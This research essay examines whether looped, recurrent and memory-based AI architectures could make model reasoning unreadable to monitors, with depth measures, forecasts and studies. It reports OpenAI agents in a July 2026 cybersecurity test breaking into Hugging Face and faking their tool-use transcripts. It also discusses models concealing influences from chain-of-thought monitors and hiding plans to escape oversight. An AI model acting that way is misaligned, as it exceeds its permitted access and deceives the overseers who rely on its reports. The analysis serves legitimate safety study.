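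Language models may learn some of this anyway. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. Its internal activity came to represent the board, and the model used that representation to play. In a more recent experiment, researchers trained transformers on driving directions in New York City until their predictions were almost flawless, but the map the models had learned was full of nonsensical and physically impossible routes. Accurate predictions on familiar journeys are weak evidence that a model has learned the street layout, and such a model might fail if a road were closed.

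The alternatives have similar trouble. Google's Genie 3 generates interactive scenes that look real, but an agent can stay in one for only a few minutes and do little beyond walking and jumping. Oliver Cameron, whose startup Odyssey builds world models, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose ones are roughly at the level of GPT-2. They will need far more data to improve, and some startups are already paying people to film themselves doing laundry. LeCun may be right about what models should predict, but his approach will still require scaling.

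### Long original thought

The last ability is working on a hard problem for a long time and finding something new. *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, a forum post debated in its comments, argues that language models are too shallow for this. A deep problem has exponentially many possible approaches, and progress on one such problem may not help with the next. A single forward pass explores almost none of these approaches, and a chain of thought explores only a few. The post's author thinks that only training explores enough of them, as when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Unlike Go, however, most problems are not easy to simulate.

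A commenter replies that a chain of thought lets a model make progress it can't make in one pass, and that this is probably sufficient with enough training. If it isn't, the commenter expects companies to notice and invest in recurrent designs. The author concedes that practically any architecture would work if it were large enough and could store gigabytes of text. The remaining disagreement is about computing resources, and Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem can't settle it because it doesn't cover how long a search would take. The author also estimates that models drop to about the intelligence of a shrimp once they leave familiar patterns, which is hard to reconcile with o1-preview's results.

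Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a net that always has holes, however finely its developers weave it. He proposes combining the model with a symbolic procedure so that the system can add to its own graph of concepts after deployment. His company says its platform designed a strong, light and flexible sheet based on a butterfly's wing. But Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar when a journalist and her editor at the publication Transformer gave it the problem, and the result looked passable to them. Scientists have also published papers on such structures for decades, so the example is weak evidence that ordinary language models couldn't have found the design.

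Silver thinks learning by imitation limits AI. His earlier system AlphaZero beat the chess engine Stockfish without studying anyone's games, and he wants to build an AI that learns everything from its own experience. This would change how AI is trained much more than it would change the architecture.

### When new also means opaque

If the sceptics are right that something is missing, *b* in the earlier formula (the chance that scaling leaves a bottleneck) rises, but *o* (the chance that the remedy is opaque) does not. Continual learning tests this distinction well, because developers can build a memory in several ways.

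Text is the most readable form of memory. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes GraphMemory, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores what it learns as linked notes in ordinary language. Rereading every note for each question would take more computation as the notes accumulated, but GraphMemory retrieves only a limited set of related notes, so the amount of memory the model reads stays about the same. In tests, this cut token use by 79–92%. Written memory therefore doesn't have to become too computationally demanding as it grows, although efficient retrieval doesn't help with skills that nobody can write down.

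Readable memory also makes it easier to investigate poor results. When the Berkeley group asked its model to predict from annual reports whether share prices would rise or fall, GEPA did poorly on future years. The researchers could read the revised instructions and see that they consisted of generic financial advice, which they could not have learned by looking at a few billion altered weights.

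Some designs update only part of the model. Google's Titans has a small memory module that changes its own weights in response to surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) extends this kind of memory so that a person can tell the model in plain language what to learn. An overseer could read that instruction, but not what the memory stored in response.

Test-time training goes further. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let a transformer go on training while it reads. Its attention covers only the last 8,000 or so tokens, and it has to store anything older in its weights. It does so in four steps:

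1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it.
2. It measures how wrong the predictions were.
3. It adjusts some of its weights to make them less wrong.
4. It reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights.

Written as a formula, each update is

W(i) = W(i−1) − η · ∇ℓ(W(i−1))

where *W* stands for the adjustable weights, *ℓ* is the average prediction error over the latest batch, ∇ℓ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. Only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the model change. Each of the altered blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned before. An earlier stage of training chooses starting weights that work well after the updates, not just before them.

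On a text of 128,000 tokens, the test-time training model with 3 billion parameters predicted slightly better than a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster, but it was much worse at recalling details. When the researchers hid a passkey in a text of that length, the transformer found it 99% of the time and the test-time training model found it 6% of the time. This is roughly the trade-off Patel described, in which the learner remembers the gist but not the exact words.

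Tandon and colleagues call their method continual learning rather than architecture design, and its layers are nearly standard. It still counts as a new architecture under the definition used here, because the updated weights carry information forward outside the text. The model also trains on its own output whenever it has written enough to fill a batch.

By a rough count, this could add a lot of hidden depth. One of the smaller models in the study has 24 layers and updates the last six. Each update depends on the previous one through a pass up those six layers and back down, or about 12 layer-steps. A text of 128,000 tokens allows 128 updates, so the longest possible chain is more than 1,500 layer-steps, compared with 24 in a single pass. This count doesn't measure actual reasoning. Every update follows the same rule, which only improves text prediction, and the experiments tested prediction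 and recall, not whether a model could develop a plan this way. The changes also last for only one text, so a developer would have to preserve them for the model to keep what it learned.

In a forum discussion, Vladimir Nesov argued that this kind of memory is a threat in itself. In an ordinary transformer, he said, reasoning that isn't written down stays shallow and ends with the session, but a model that learns by updating its weights could accumulate hidden reasoning across sessions. Rauno Arike, a researcher who has written about hidden reasoning, replied that where a model learned its facts matters less than how much reasoning it can do with them without writing it down. If a plan to get around safety measures takes more steps than fit in one forward pass, the model still has to write them out, whether it learned the facts before release or last week. He made one exception, for a model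 that comes across a document laying out the whole strategy.

Arike's reply works if the updates only supply facts to a shallow model, but it is weaker if each update can build on conclusions the model has already stored. A commenter under *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* expects the second case, with a hidden chain that grows with context length and has no fixed limit. The commenter adds that models that invent something, learn it, and then build on it could develop their own concepts and languages. At that point, even a chain of thought in ordinary tokens might not help a reader.

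It is harder to say whether self-distillation keeps reasoning readable. Suppose a model works out in writing one week that a certain log file is never checked, and its developer distils that session into the model's weights. The next week the model can use that conclusion without writing it down, and reason in text about what to do with it. Each step was readable at some point, but a monitor that reads only the second week's transcript would miss half of the argument. Someone would have to keep the old transcripts and connect them. So Arike is right that the long reasoning has to appear somewhere, though over many rounds it might be scattered across thousands of users' sessions.

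According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in 2026 that if a model keeps learning, safety tests done before its release may no longer be valid. The same problem arises when a model learns by keeping written notes, but an overseer can inspect and delete the notes.

The remedies for the other abilities differ just as much in how readable they would be. JEPA predicts in vectors by design, so a planner built on it would compare possible futures in a form nobody could read directly. Silver's approach could be opaque even on a plain transformer, because nothing would lead a model to reason in human words if it never learned from human writing. Cao's symbolic rules and Chollet's short programs are written in a form people can check. The neural network that suggests which rule or program to try would be as hard to read as any other, but an overseer could still examine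 what it chose.

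## The case that hidden reasoning will come because it is cheaper

Developers could also adopt a new architecture simply because it costs less, even if transformers can already do everything they need. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs each token through the same 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer model. Its developers could have built 44 separate layers, but storing the weights would have taken roughly twice as much memory. Kahn (2026), in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, also links Astra's looped layers to efficiency.

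This argument concerns *a* in the earlier formula, the probability that developers choose opaque reasoning when they don't have to. Suppose *a* is 90% instead of 40%, with *b* and *o* still at 50%. The probability of hidden reasoning is then 92.5%, and a proof that scaling is enough would lower it only to 90%, so the dispute between LeCun and the believers in scaling would hardly matter for readability.

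Two loops through a model's layers add little hidden reasoning. A vector-feedback design like COCONUT could add far more. It might also answer questions in fewer passes, which would make it cheaper to run, but it is more expensive to train.

### How much a token can carry

The usual argument for vectors starts from how little information a word contains. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, put numbers on this. Picking one item out of *N* equally likely ones takes log₂ *N* bits, so a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries

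log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

A token carries about as much information as a single number inside the model, if the developer stores each number in 16 bits. Feeding back a vector of thousands of such numbers could therefore transmit more than 1,000 times as much information as a token. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare today's models to a person with short-term memory loss, who has to keep writing notes to remember what they were thinking a few minutes ago.

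The figure of 16.6 bits is a maximum. If a model is already 90% sure of the next word, that word adds only about 0.15 bits but takes a full forward pass like any other. Much of a chain of thought consists of words that make the sentences grammatical, and a model that skipped them might reach the same answer in far fewer passes. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* reports that COCONUT used about a tenth as many tokens as a model that wrote out its steps and did equally well on one logic test, but did worse on school mathematics.

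Quanta also mentions the computation needed to convert vectors into words. This matters for COCONUT, which Meta's researchers built from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, because nearly a third of those weights are in the table that links vectors to tokens. In a model thousands of times larger, the table holds a much smaller share of the weights, so most of the reduction in computation would have to come from needing fewer passes.

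A model may not use all of a vector's capacity. In the earlier chain of sums, the next step needs only the number 665, which can fit in one token. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, a forum post, acknowledges that a richer channel helps only if more than about 17 of the roughly 10,000 bits computed in a pass are useful. The post considers this plausible, since reinforcement learning might make more of the bits useful over time. But a narrow channel may also help, because the early layers can specialise in reading text if they don't have to handle everything the late layers computed.

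The extra bits seem most likely to help before a model has settled on one of several options. A model solving a maze in words can write about five routes one at a time, or pick one and risk having to backtrack. A vector might represent some support for all five at once. Shibo Hao, who worked on COCONUT as an intern at Meta, thinks this way of reasoning is fundamentally different because it can keep uncertainties open until the answer.

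Some of the saving might be possible while the model still reasons in words. The forum post suggests having the model write many English tokens in each pass while it is thinking, then one at a time for the final answer. This would carry more information from one pass to the next and keep the reasoning in English, but the author concedes that the post doesn't explain how to get a model to write many good tokens in one pass.

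For looped models, a fixed budget also limits the gain. As Astral Codex Ten, a blog by one of the contributors to *AI 2027*, points out, the more computation a model spends on each token, the fewer tokens it can afford. Suppose it writes *n* tokens and runs each one *k* times through *L* layers. Ignoring the cost of attending to a long context, the total computation is proportional to

n × L × k

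and so is the longest possible chain of reasoning. A model that writes 10,000 tokens with 100 layers can do a million steps in sequence. If it loops twice and writes 5,000 tokens, it can still do a million steps, but an overseer gets half as many places to look. The developer gains only if each token improves enough to make up for having fewer of them. Astral Codex Ten infers that OpenAI found the best balance at a few loops, not a thousand.

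### Why transformers are cheap to train

Transformers became dominant partly because developers can train them on a whole passage at once. During pretraining, this works as follows:

1. Software feeds the entire passage into the model. It doesn't have to wait for the model to write anything, because a person has already written the text.
2. At each layer, the chips compute the vectors for all positions at the same time. This is possible because each vector depends only on the layer below, which is already finished.
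3. At the top, the model predicts the next token at every position, and software compares each prediction with the token that actually follows.
4. All of these comparisons contribute to one adjustment of the weights.

With 100 layers and a passage of 8,000 tokens, the model makes 8,000 predictions in 100 sequential steps. Now suppose the model receives its own last vector in place of the next word, so that

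h(0, t) = h(L, t−1)

The input at the second position is then unknown until the first position has gone through all 100 layers. The third has to wait for the second, and so on, so the same passage takes 8,000 × 100, or 800,000, sequential steps. The amount of arithmetic is about the same, but the chips are designed to do many multiplications at once, and most of their capacity would go unused.

A developer could keep the chips busy by training on thousands of passages side by side. Beyond a certain number, though, extra passages add little to what the model learns from each update. The updates also still take longer, and training runs rarely last more than about six months, so the model sees less data.

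Looped transformers avoid most of this penalty. As *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains, their recurrence runs through the depth of the model rather than from one position to the next. Looping the whole stack twice raises the 100 sequential steps to 200, but the chips can still process all 8,000 positions together. The form of hidden reasoning that is cheapest to train is therefore also limited to a small, fixed amount, at least while the number of loops stays low.

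### How reinforcement learning changes the calculation

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the text itself. Each token depends on the ones before it, so even an ordinary transformer generates its answer one token at a time, and feeding back a vector adds no further waiting at this stage. The transformer still has the advantage that, once the answer is complete, software can calculate the updates for all its tokens in parallel, whereas a model that reasoned in vectors may need to trace its errors back through the whole chain.

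A simplified calculation shows why the share of reinforcement learning matters. Let *r* be its share of the training cost of an ordinary transformer, and let *s* be the factor by which recurrence raises the cost of everything else. If recurrence adds nothing to the cost of reinforcement learning, the total cost compared with an ordinary transformer is

(1 − r)·s + r

If *s* is 10, a value chosen for illustration, the recurrent model costs 9.9 times as much to train when reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of the cost. At 50% it costs 5.5 times as much, and at 90% only 1.9 times.

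Until recently, developers spent roughly 100 times as much computing power on pretraining as on all later training. When xAI announced its model Grok 4 in 2025, it seemed to imply that the two amounts had become about equal. An equal split makes recurrence more feasible, but the example shows that it still leaves a large penalty if the developer uses recurrence from the start.

A developer could avoid most of the penalty by pretraining an ordinary transformer and adding the vector channel only for reinforcement learning. But it would then be hard to get the model to use the channel, because human text contains no reasoning in vectors for it to imitate. Astral Codex Ten similarly says that OpenAI doesn't let a model loop until it has solved the problem because nobody can currently train one to do that.

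*AI 2027* similarly guesses that leading companies had not adopted vector-based reasoning because the gain was small relative to the inefficiency in training. It also guesses that they had not added it after pretraining partly because later training was a small part of the process. If both guesses are right, the growth of reinforcement learning removes one obstacle, but companies still need better techniques.

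### What else holds developers back

Long recurrent chains are hard to train even when computing power is plentiful. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps that led to an answer. After 100 steps, a signal that shrinks by 10% at each step has less than 0.003% of its original strength, while one that grows by 10% at each step is almost 14,000 times as strong. One remedy is to send the signal back through only the last few steps, which makes training more stable but gives the model less guidance about the earlier ones. Researchers have known about this problem for about thirty years, so a quick solution seems unlikely.

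Hao told Quanta in 2025 that large companies were unlikely to switch soon because they had invested heavily in existing architectures and would have to re-engineer them. Luke Zettlemoyer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called latent reasoning exciting but warned that a model not limited to words could find many unhelpful ways to reason.

Readable reasoning also has commercial value. If a model doesn't follow an instruction, a customer who can read its reasoning may find which sentence in the prompt caused the error and reword it. Developers can use the same text to see where a model goes wrong and what to train it on next. Some safeguards also depend on text. Anthropic's classifiers for blocking misuse monitor what a model writes, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models on written reasoning.

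This gives a company a reason to offer some readable account of the reasoning, but not necessarily to keep the reasoning itself in words. Companies can already hide the raw chain of thought and show customers only a final answer. A model that thought in vectors could still write a summary for debugging, and in *AI 2027* the researchers have to ask their model for one. A summary might satisfy customers, but an overseer could not easily check it against the vectors, so monitoring could become much weaker even if customers still demanded explanations.

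Competition could also outweigh these benefits. A company that keeps its models readable loses customers if a rival's opaque model is much better or cheaper. Mint's *Caution*, a September 2026 opinion column, infers from Astra's reported design that OpenAI has already decided this commercial edge is worth pursuing. The pressure on other companies to follow depends on how much opaque reasoning saves.

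### When forecasters expect the change

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses thousands of automated researchers to develop vector-based reasoning and memory in March 2027. In an accompanying note, the authors forecast that the tradeoff for this approach would look much better by April 2027. They also acknowledge that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English.

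In July 2025, the *AI 2027* team pushed back their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human coders by a year and a half, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. Automated researchers make the breakthrough in their story, so slower progress on coding would probably delay it too. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a forum post, predicts that language models will still reason in text that year. But it also predicts broad agreement that language models are reaching a plateau, so it describes less progress than *AI 2027* does.

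In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, the safety researcher Fabien Roger proposes a definition of when an AI still reasons in text. The model must never perform more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through words that make sense to at least some readers, though the words don't have to describe its reasoning faithfully. It must also use at least a million serial operations to produce its answer, which excludes a model that does very little reasoning.

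Roger counts only heavy operations, such as matrix multiplications. An ordinary transformer layer has four, so a forward pass of GPT-3, which has 96 layers, has about 400. A model of that size could therefore feed its vectors back about 250 times before exceeding the limit of 100,000 serial operations. If a neuron takes a millisecond to fire, that limit roughly corresponds to a person thinking for 100 seconds without making a note.

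His question concerns the first publicly announced AI that speeds up AI progress thirtyfold. In December 2025, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, gave a 47% probability that such an AI would reason in text, down from 56% in May. Only about ten people had traded on it.

*When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, concerns an earlier event. In August 2025, the median answer was 19 June 2027, with a quarter of the probability before mid-September 2026 and a quarter after mid-September 2028. A forum comment late that year gave the date as 11 October 2027, and in mid-November Metaculus showed 1 December 2027. The number of forecasters grew from 13 to 49 between August and November, so the later date may reflect new participants more than earlier forecasters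 changing their minds.

In a related Metaculus question, *AI model conducting reasoning via non natural language* (2025), forecasters gave an 18% chance that by 15 May 2025 a leading model would be publicly and unambiguously known to do much of its reasoning outside natural language. The question resolved no.

Three more Manifold markets use quite different definitions:

- Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?* requires the best model to reuse the same weights on a vector at least once before it produces words. Its creator has confirmed that looped blocks count.
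- *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* requires a design in which vectors can pass through part of the network an arbitrary number of times without becoming tokens.
- Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* asks whether people can follow the model's thinking. A chain of thought that began in English and became unintelligible would probably count.

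The table applies these definitions and Roger's to three possible models, each assumed to be advanced enough for the question to apply.

| Question | Latest probability of a move away from text | Two fixed loops | Unlimited vector feedback | Tokens that have become gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roger's market | 53% (December 2025) | Doesn't count | Counts beyond 100,000 operations | Counts |
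| Manifold, latent space | 39% by January 2027, 57% by January 2028, 65% by January 2029 (April 2026) | Counts | Counts | Probably doesn't count |
| At least one leading model | 38% by January 2027, 50% by July 2027, 87% by January 2030 (December 2025) | Probably doesn't count | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Manifold, thinking people can't follow | 70% by the end of 2030 (February 2026) | Probably doesn't count | Counts | Probably counts |

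These prices deserve little weight. In mid-December 2025, traders gave a 54% chance that at least one leading model would use neuralese by January 2028, and a 55% chance on the companion market, *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?*, that all of them would. The second chance can't be higher than the first, since all of them can't use it unless at least one does. Seven people had traded on one market and two on the other.

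All of these prices also predate the September 2026 reports about Astra. If the reports are right and Astra counts as the best model, the market on latent space should resolve to yes. But Astra would still easily count as reasoning in text under Roger's definition, because even a 500-layer model performs only about 2,000 serial operations in a forward pass.

Researchers disagree over whether to prohibit any reuse of vectors or to limit the total amount of hidden computation. According to *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos*, a September 2026 forum post, technical experts mostly prefer to limit the total, but nobody has set a numerical limit. Roger chose his figure to settle a bet, and as a safety limit it would let a model the size of GPT-3 do 250 times as much hidden reasoning as it can do in one pass.

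## How much hidden computation scaling adds

Hidden computation has to be counted before it can be limited. The amount also affects how much the disagreement between the three positions matters. If a large transformer could do far more than a small one between one word and the next, readable reasoning would erode even if scaling were enough without new architectures. If scaling adds little hidden computation, most of the danger comes from new architectures, and much depends on whether developers adopt them.

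### From layers to elementary steps

Layers have no exact definition, although they are the obvious unit for measuring hidden computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a normalisation step, which rescales a vector, should count as a separate layer, and whether an attention layer is deeper than a simpler one. They avoid these questions by treating the model as a circuit of elementary operations. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number.

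The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. This is also roughly how long the calculation would take with a separate processor for every gate, so work that can happen side by side adds nothing. The depth of a model is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

depth(f) = min over circuits C for f of [ max over paths P in C of length(P) ]

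The circuits can't be arbitrarily large, because a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would make any calculation look shallow.

Suppose a tiny network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps), and replaces a negative result with zero (one step). The output takes one step to multiply and two to add. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

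Adding numbers in pairs halves the count each round, as with the cup swaps, so adding *n* numbers takes only log₂ *n* rounds.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that doesn't go through any point people can read. In an ordinary transformer, the readable points are the tokens, so the longest such path is a single forward pass at the end of the longest text the model can handle.

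Nobody can check every possible circuit, so the published figures for depth are upper bounds. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a bound of 4,490 for the model with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many weights, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Most of that increase comes from its having 62 layers instead of 26.

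Hidden paths grow very differently in other designs. In a recurrent network, a hidden path can run up through the layers and along the text, so its length grows with the number of layers *plus* the number of tokens. In a design like COCONUT, each hidden thought passes through every layer, so the path's length grows with the number of layers *times* the number of thoughts. If a model can read vectors from a lasting memory, work on them and write new ones back, neither its size nor its context length limits how long the path can get.

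A mixture of experts doesn't reliably make the hidden chain shorter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared one such model, with a depth of 4,096, to Gemma 3 12B, for which the same software gave 11,268. But their mixture of experts had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they measured it on a much shorter text. A later Google paper, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), gives a higher upper bound for Gemma 4 26B, a mixture of experts (21,235), than for Gemma 4 31B, which uses all its weights for every token (13,750). Automatic calculations miss some shortcuts, so part of this gap may come from how engineers wrote each model's code.

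### Who decides what is readable

Which points count as readable can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Engels and colleagues studied DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts a whole block of text at once. It starts from random tokens and revises the block in up to 48 rounds. Each round passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a weighted average of the vectors for the words the model predicts are likely there.

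If people can't read those vectors, the model's depth is up to 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model Google based it on. If they can, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the ordinary model. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would reduce the higher figure to about a third of its value.

Engels and colleagues make a decent case for the lower number. When they removed every candidate word with a probability below 3% from the vectors, the model did about as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. The remaining candidates were mostly guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. The researchers also found that monitors could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's written reasoning as from Gemma 4's. But they warn that this depends on how Google built and trained the model, and that a lot of reinforcement learning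 on final answers could make similar vectors much harder to read.

Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research would still count the vectors as unreadable. Their version of the measure, NLS depth, uses the test described earlier, which requires outputs rooted in human-made material. An average of several words fails this test because it does not appear in the human text the model was trained on and has no clear counterpart in language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, however, think such averages should usually count as readable, since they still consist of words.

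The Redwood test also excludes any token through which a training signal passes backwards. During COCONUT's training, the signal from a later pass adjusts the vector from an earlier one in small steps that improve performance, and nothing keeps the vector close to language. Reinforcement learning on ordinary text mostly selects among things the model might already have written, so it is less likely to produce a new medium for reasoning.

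The test allows garbled text, so illegible writing doesn't raise NLS depth. This lets a company calculate the figure before training, and it doesn't reward the company for making the chain of thought look like clean English, which might make the reasoning less honest. Sheffield and colleagues also suspect that garbled text will be easier to fix than hidden vectors.

The measure applies to a whole AI system, not just one model. Text messages between agents add no depth, just like written notes. Weight updates during a session add depth, but ordinary further training between sessions doesn't, even after release. The measure therefore can't settle the earlier argument between Nesov and Arike, because it would not count conclusions that a model accumulated in its weights from one session to the next.

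### What happens when a transformer grows

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width (how many numbers each vector contains) and *S* is the length of the context in tokens. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. A layer here includes both an attention layer and the MLP layer after it.

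Each layer does four large multiplications in sequence, and each one adds up at least *d* numbers, which explains the first term. Attention combines information from up to *S* positions, which explains the second term. The 17 covers smaller operations.

Suppose a model has 100 layers, vectors of 16,384 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens. Since 2¹⁴ is 16,384 and 2¹⁷ is 131,072, its depth is

100 × (4 × 14 + 17 + 17) = 9,000

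| Model | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| The example | 9,000 |
| Context twice as long | 9,100 |
| Vectors twice as wide | 9,400 |
| Twice as many layers, or the same layers run twice | 18,000 |
| Vectors fed back through 1,000 full passes | 9,000,000 |

Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights in the layers but adds less than 5% to the depth. If a developer spends a larger budget mainly on width, the model does much more in parallel, but its longest hidden chain grows almost no longer.

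The formula also gives 1,976 for Gemma 3 1B, close to the 1,954 that Sheffield and colleagues find by a detailed count. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the same model at 4,490 because the two groups define a step differently. Redwood's gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so several small operations often fit into one gate. Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same counting rules, and the ratio between two models' counts is more informative than either count alone.

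### The trend in open models

By Redwood's count, no openly published model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000. (Google's software gives 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B, but it counts more steps for the same work.) Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any secret model had a depth of more than twice 17,000, and Pachocki's statement that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4 fits their guess.

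Two recent Chinese models are unusually deep for their number of layers. Kimi-K3 replaces some ordinary attention with a method that keeps a running summary of the text in vectors and updates it at every token. Software can combine these updates in a branching pattern, much like adding numbers in pairs, so the number of sequential steps grows far more slowly than the text. Processing the updates one after another, as in a recurrent network, would make the hidden chain very long. Sheffield and colleagues consider the extra depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from ordinary layers.

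They treat the other exception, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a flaw in their own definition. Twice in each of its 61 layers, the model rescales a small set of numbers over and over until they balance. Each of these procedures adds about 100 steps, so together they add

61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200

But each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't contain any reasoning. A better measure might give less weight to long paths that involve very little computation. Without that correction, a company's figure could be high for harmless reasons, and outsiders couldn't tell without knowing some details of the design.

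To project the trend, Sheffield and colleagues start from the number of weights that a model uses for each token. Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of that number. A common rule for efficient training is to increase the weights and the training data in equal proportion, so the weights grow as the square root of the total computing power. Depth then grows as the eighth root. If training compute keeps rising fivefold each year, as it has for leading models, the yearly growth in depth is

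5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22

which means a doubling every three to four years. At that rate, ordinary scaling would take about 34 years to multiply depth by 1,000. A design that fed its vectors back 1,000 times would do it in one step.

The projection could be wrong, since developers might find that deeper models have become a better use of computing power. But the conclusion would hold even if the projection were fairly far off. If depth grew as the fourth root of computing power instead of the eighth, it would double about every 21 months, and a thousandfold increase in depth would still take around 17 years. So on this measure, people who expect scaling to leave the hidden chain fairly short are right. Looping is a more immediate concern, because running every layer twice adds as much depth as several years of ordinary growth.

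### Whether a short chain is short enough

A chain that grows slowly may already be long enough to cause trouble. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has been asking circuit complexity experts about arguments of this kind. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes him as saying that, so far, they agree a limit on depth only helps much if it is "*very low*". He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The post's author takes him to mean hundreds of layers, because every current model already exceeds a few hundred elementary steps.

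Some mathematics supports the experts. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a transformer can track a changing state, such as the ball under the cups, or work out whether a chain of links connects two points. The number of layers it needs for this grows only with the logarithm of its context length. Suppose you have a list of direct train connections and want to know whether a traveller can get from one town to another. A model with enough room for parallel work could first find every pair of towns connected by at most two trains, then by at most four, then eight. After 17 rounds it would cover journeys of up to 131,072 trains, more than could be listed in the example model's context. That model has 100 layers, nearly six for each round.

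Planning may be harder to shorten in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to planning when the outcomes of actions are uncertain, which complexity theorists believe shallow circuits can't solve in general. This is encouraging if sabotage requires a lot of planning. But the result concerns problems that grow without limit, and a model may only need a short plan to escape oversight.

The post's author became more worried about this after July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents faked the records of their tool use in their transcripts. A model that can do this only has to work out in one pass how to hide some of its activity, rather than a complete escape plan. It can then do the rest of its thinking unmonitored.

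The author guesses that twice GPT-4's depth isn't enough to devise a robust strategy of this kind, but that ten or twenty times might be. If depth grows 1.22 times a year, ordinary scaling would take 11 to 15 years to reach that. A looped model might get there much sooner if running the same layers again helps as much as adding new ones, but the author doubts that it does.

Limiting the number of loops per token may not be enough to prevent this. A transformer stores vectors from earlier tokens in a cache, which attention reads. In a standard design, each layer can only read what the layers below it produced. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a September 2026 forum post, points out that some looped models share one cache among all their loops. The first loop on a new token can then read what the last loop on the previous token wrote, which restores a path from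 late layers to early ones that doesn't pass through text. Sheffield and colleagues agree that depth would then grow with the number of tokens, so a model that ran only four loops on each token could still build a very long hidden chain over a whole answer.

Depth also leaves out work done in parallel. A thousand models exchanging vectors could do far more unseen work than one model in the same time, without much more depth. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also counting the total computation done by any group of models that communicate without text. Ordinary scaling increases this total much faster than it increases depth.

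### What a design permits and what a model does

Depth limits how many steps of reasoning a model can do in one forward pass, but a model may do far fewer. Training can change how many it does without changing the depth. For example, a developer can train a model to do several steps in one forward pass that it used to write out, which leaves an overseer less to read. Better pretraining seems to have a similar effect, since OpenAI found that it improves the answers models give without written steps.

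More depth doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested this on Ouro, a family of small looped models from ByteDance. They could change the number of loops after training, which let them vary the depth while keeping the weights the same. The larger version has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, which gives it the depth of a 192-layer model, or eight times for the depth of a 384-layer model.

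In five of the eight tasks, the researchers gave the model a question and the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, they added a condition that should affect the answer. In some prompts, they also told the model to conceal what had influenced it. A separate model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it revealed that the guess or condition had led to the answer.

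The results depended heavily on the task. When the smaller Ouro model was told to conceal the influence, its monitorability score on logic questions fell from 77.9% to 41.8% as its loops doubled from four to eight. The score also fell from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. On the other five tasks, the chain of thought stayed about as revealing as before. Changes in accuracy didn't explain the pattern. Wang and colleagues also found no sign that looped models were consistently harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth.

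This is good evidence that depth alone poorly predicts what a model will reveal. It is much weaker evidence about long hidden reasoning, because a model needs very few steps to copy a user's guess without mentioning it. The Ouro models are also tiny by current standards, and eight loops is twice their normal setting. A large model trained with the extra loops from the start might make much more use of them.

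## Whether larger models draw more conclusions from their training data

Scaling could also add to hidden reasoning by helping models draw more conclusions during training, even if the chain of reasoning inside one forward pass barely grows. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by teaching models new facts and asking what follows from them.

### Acting on a description

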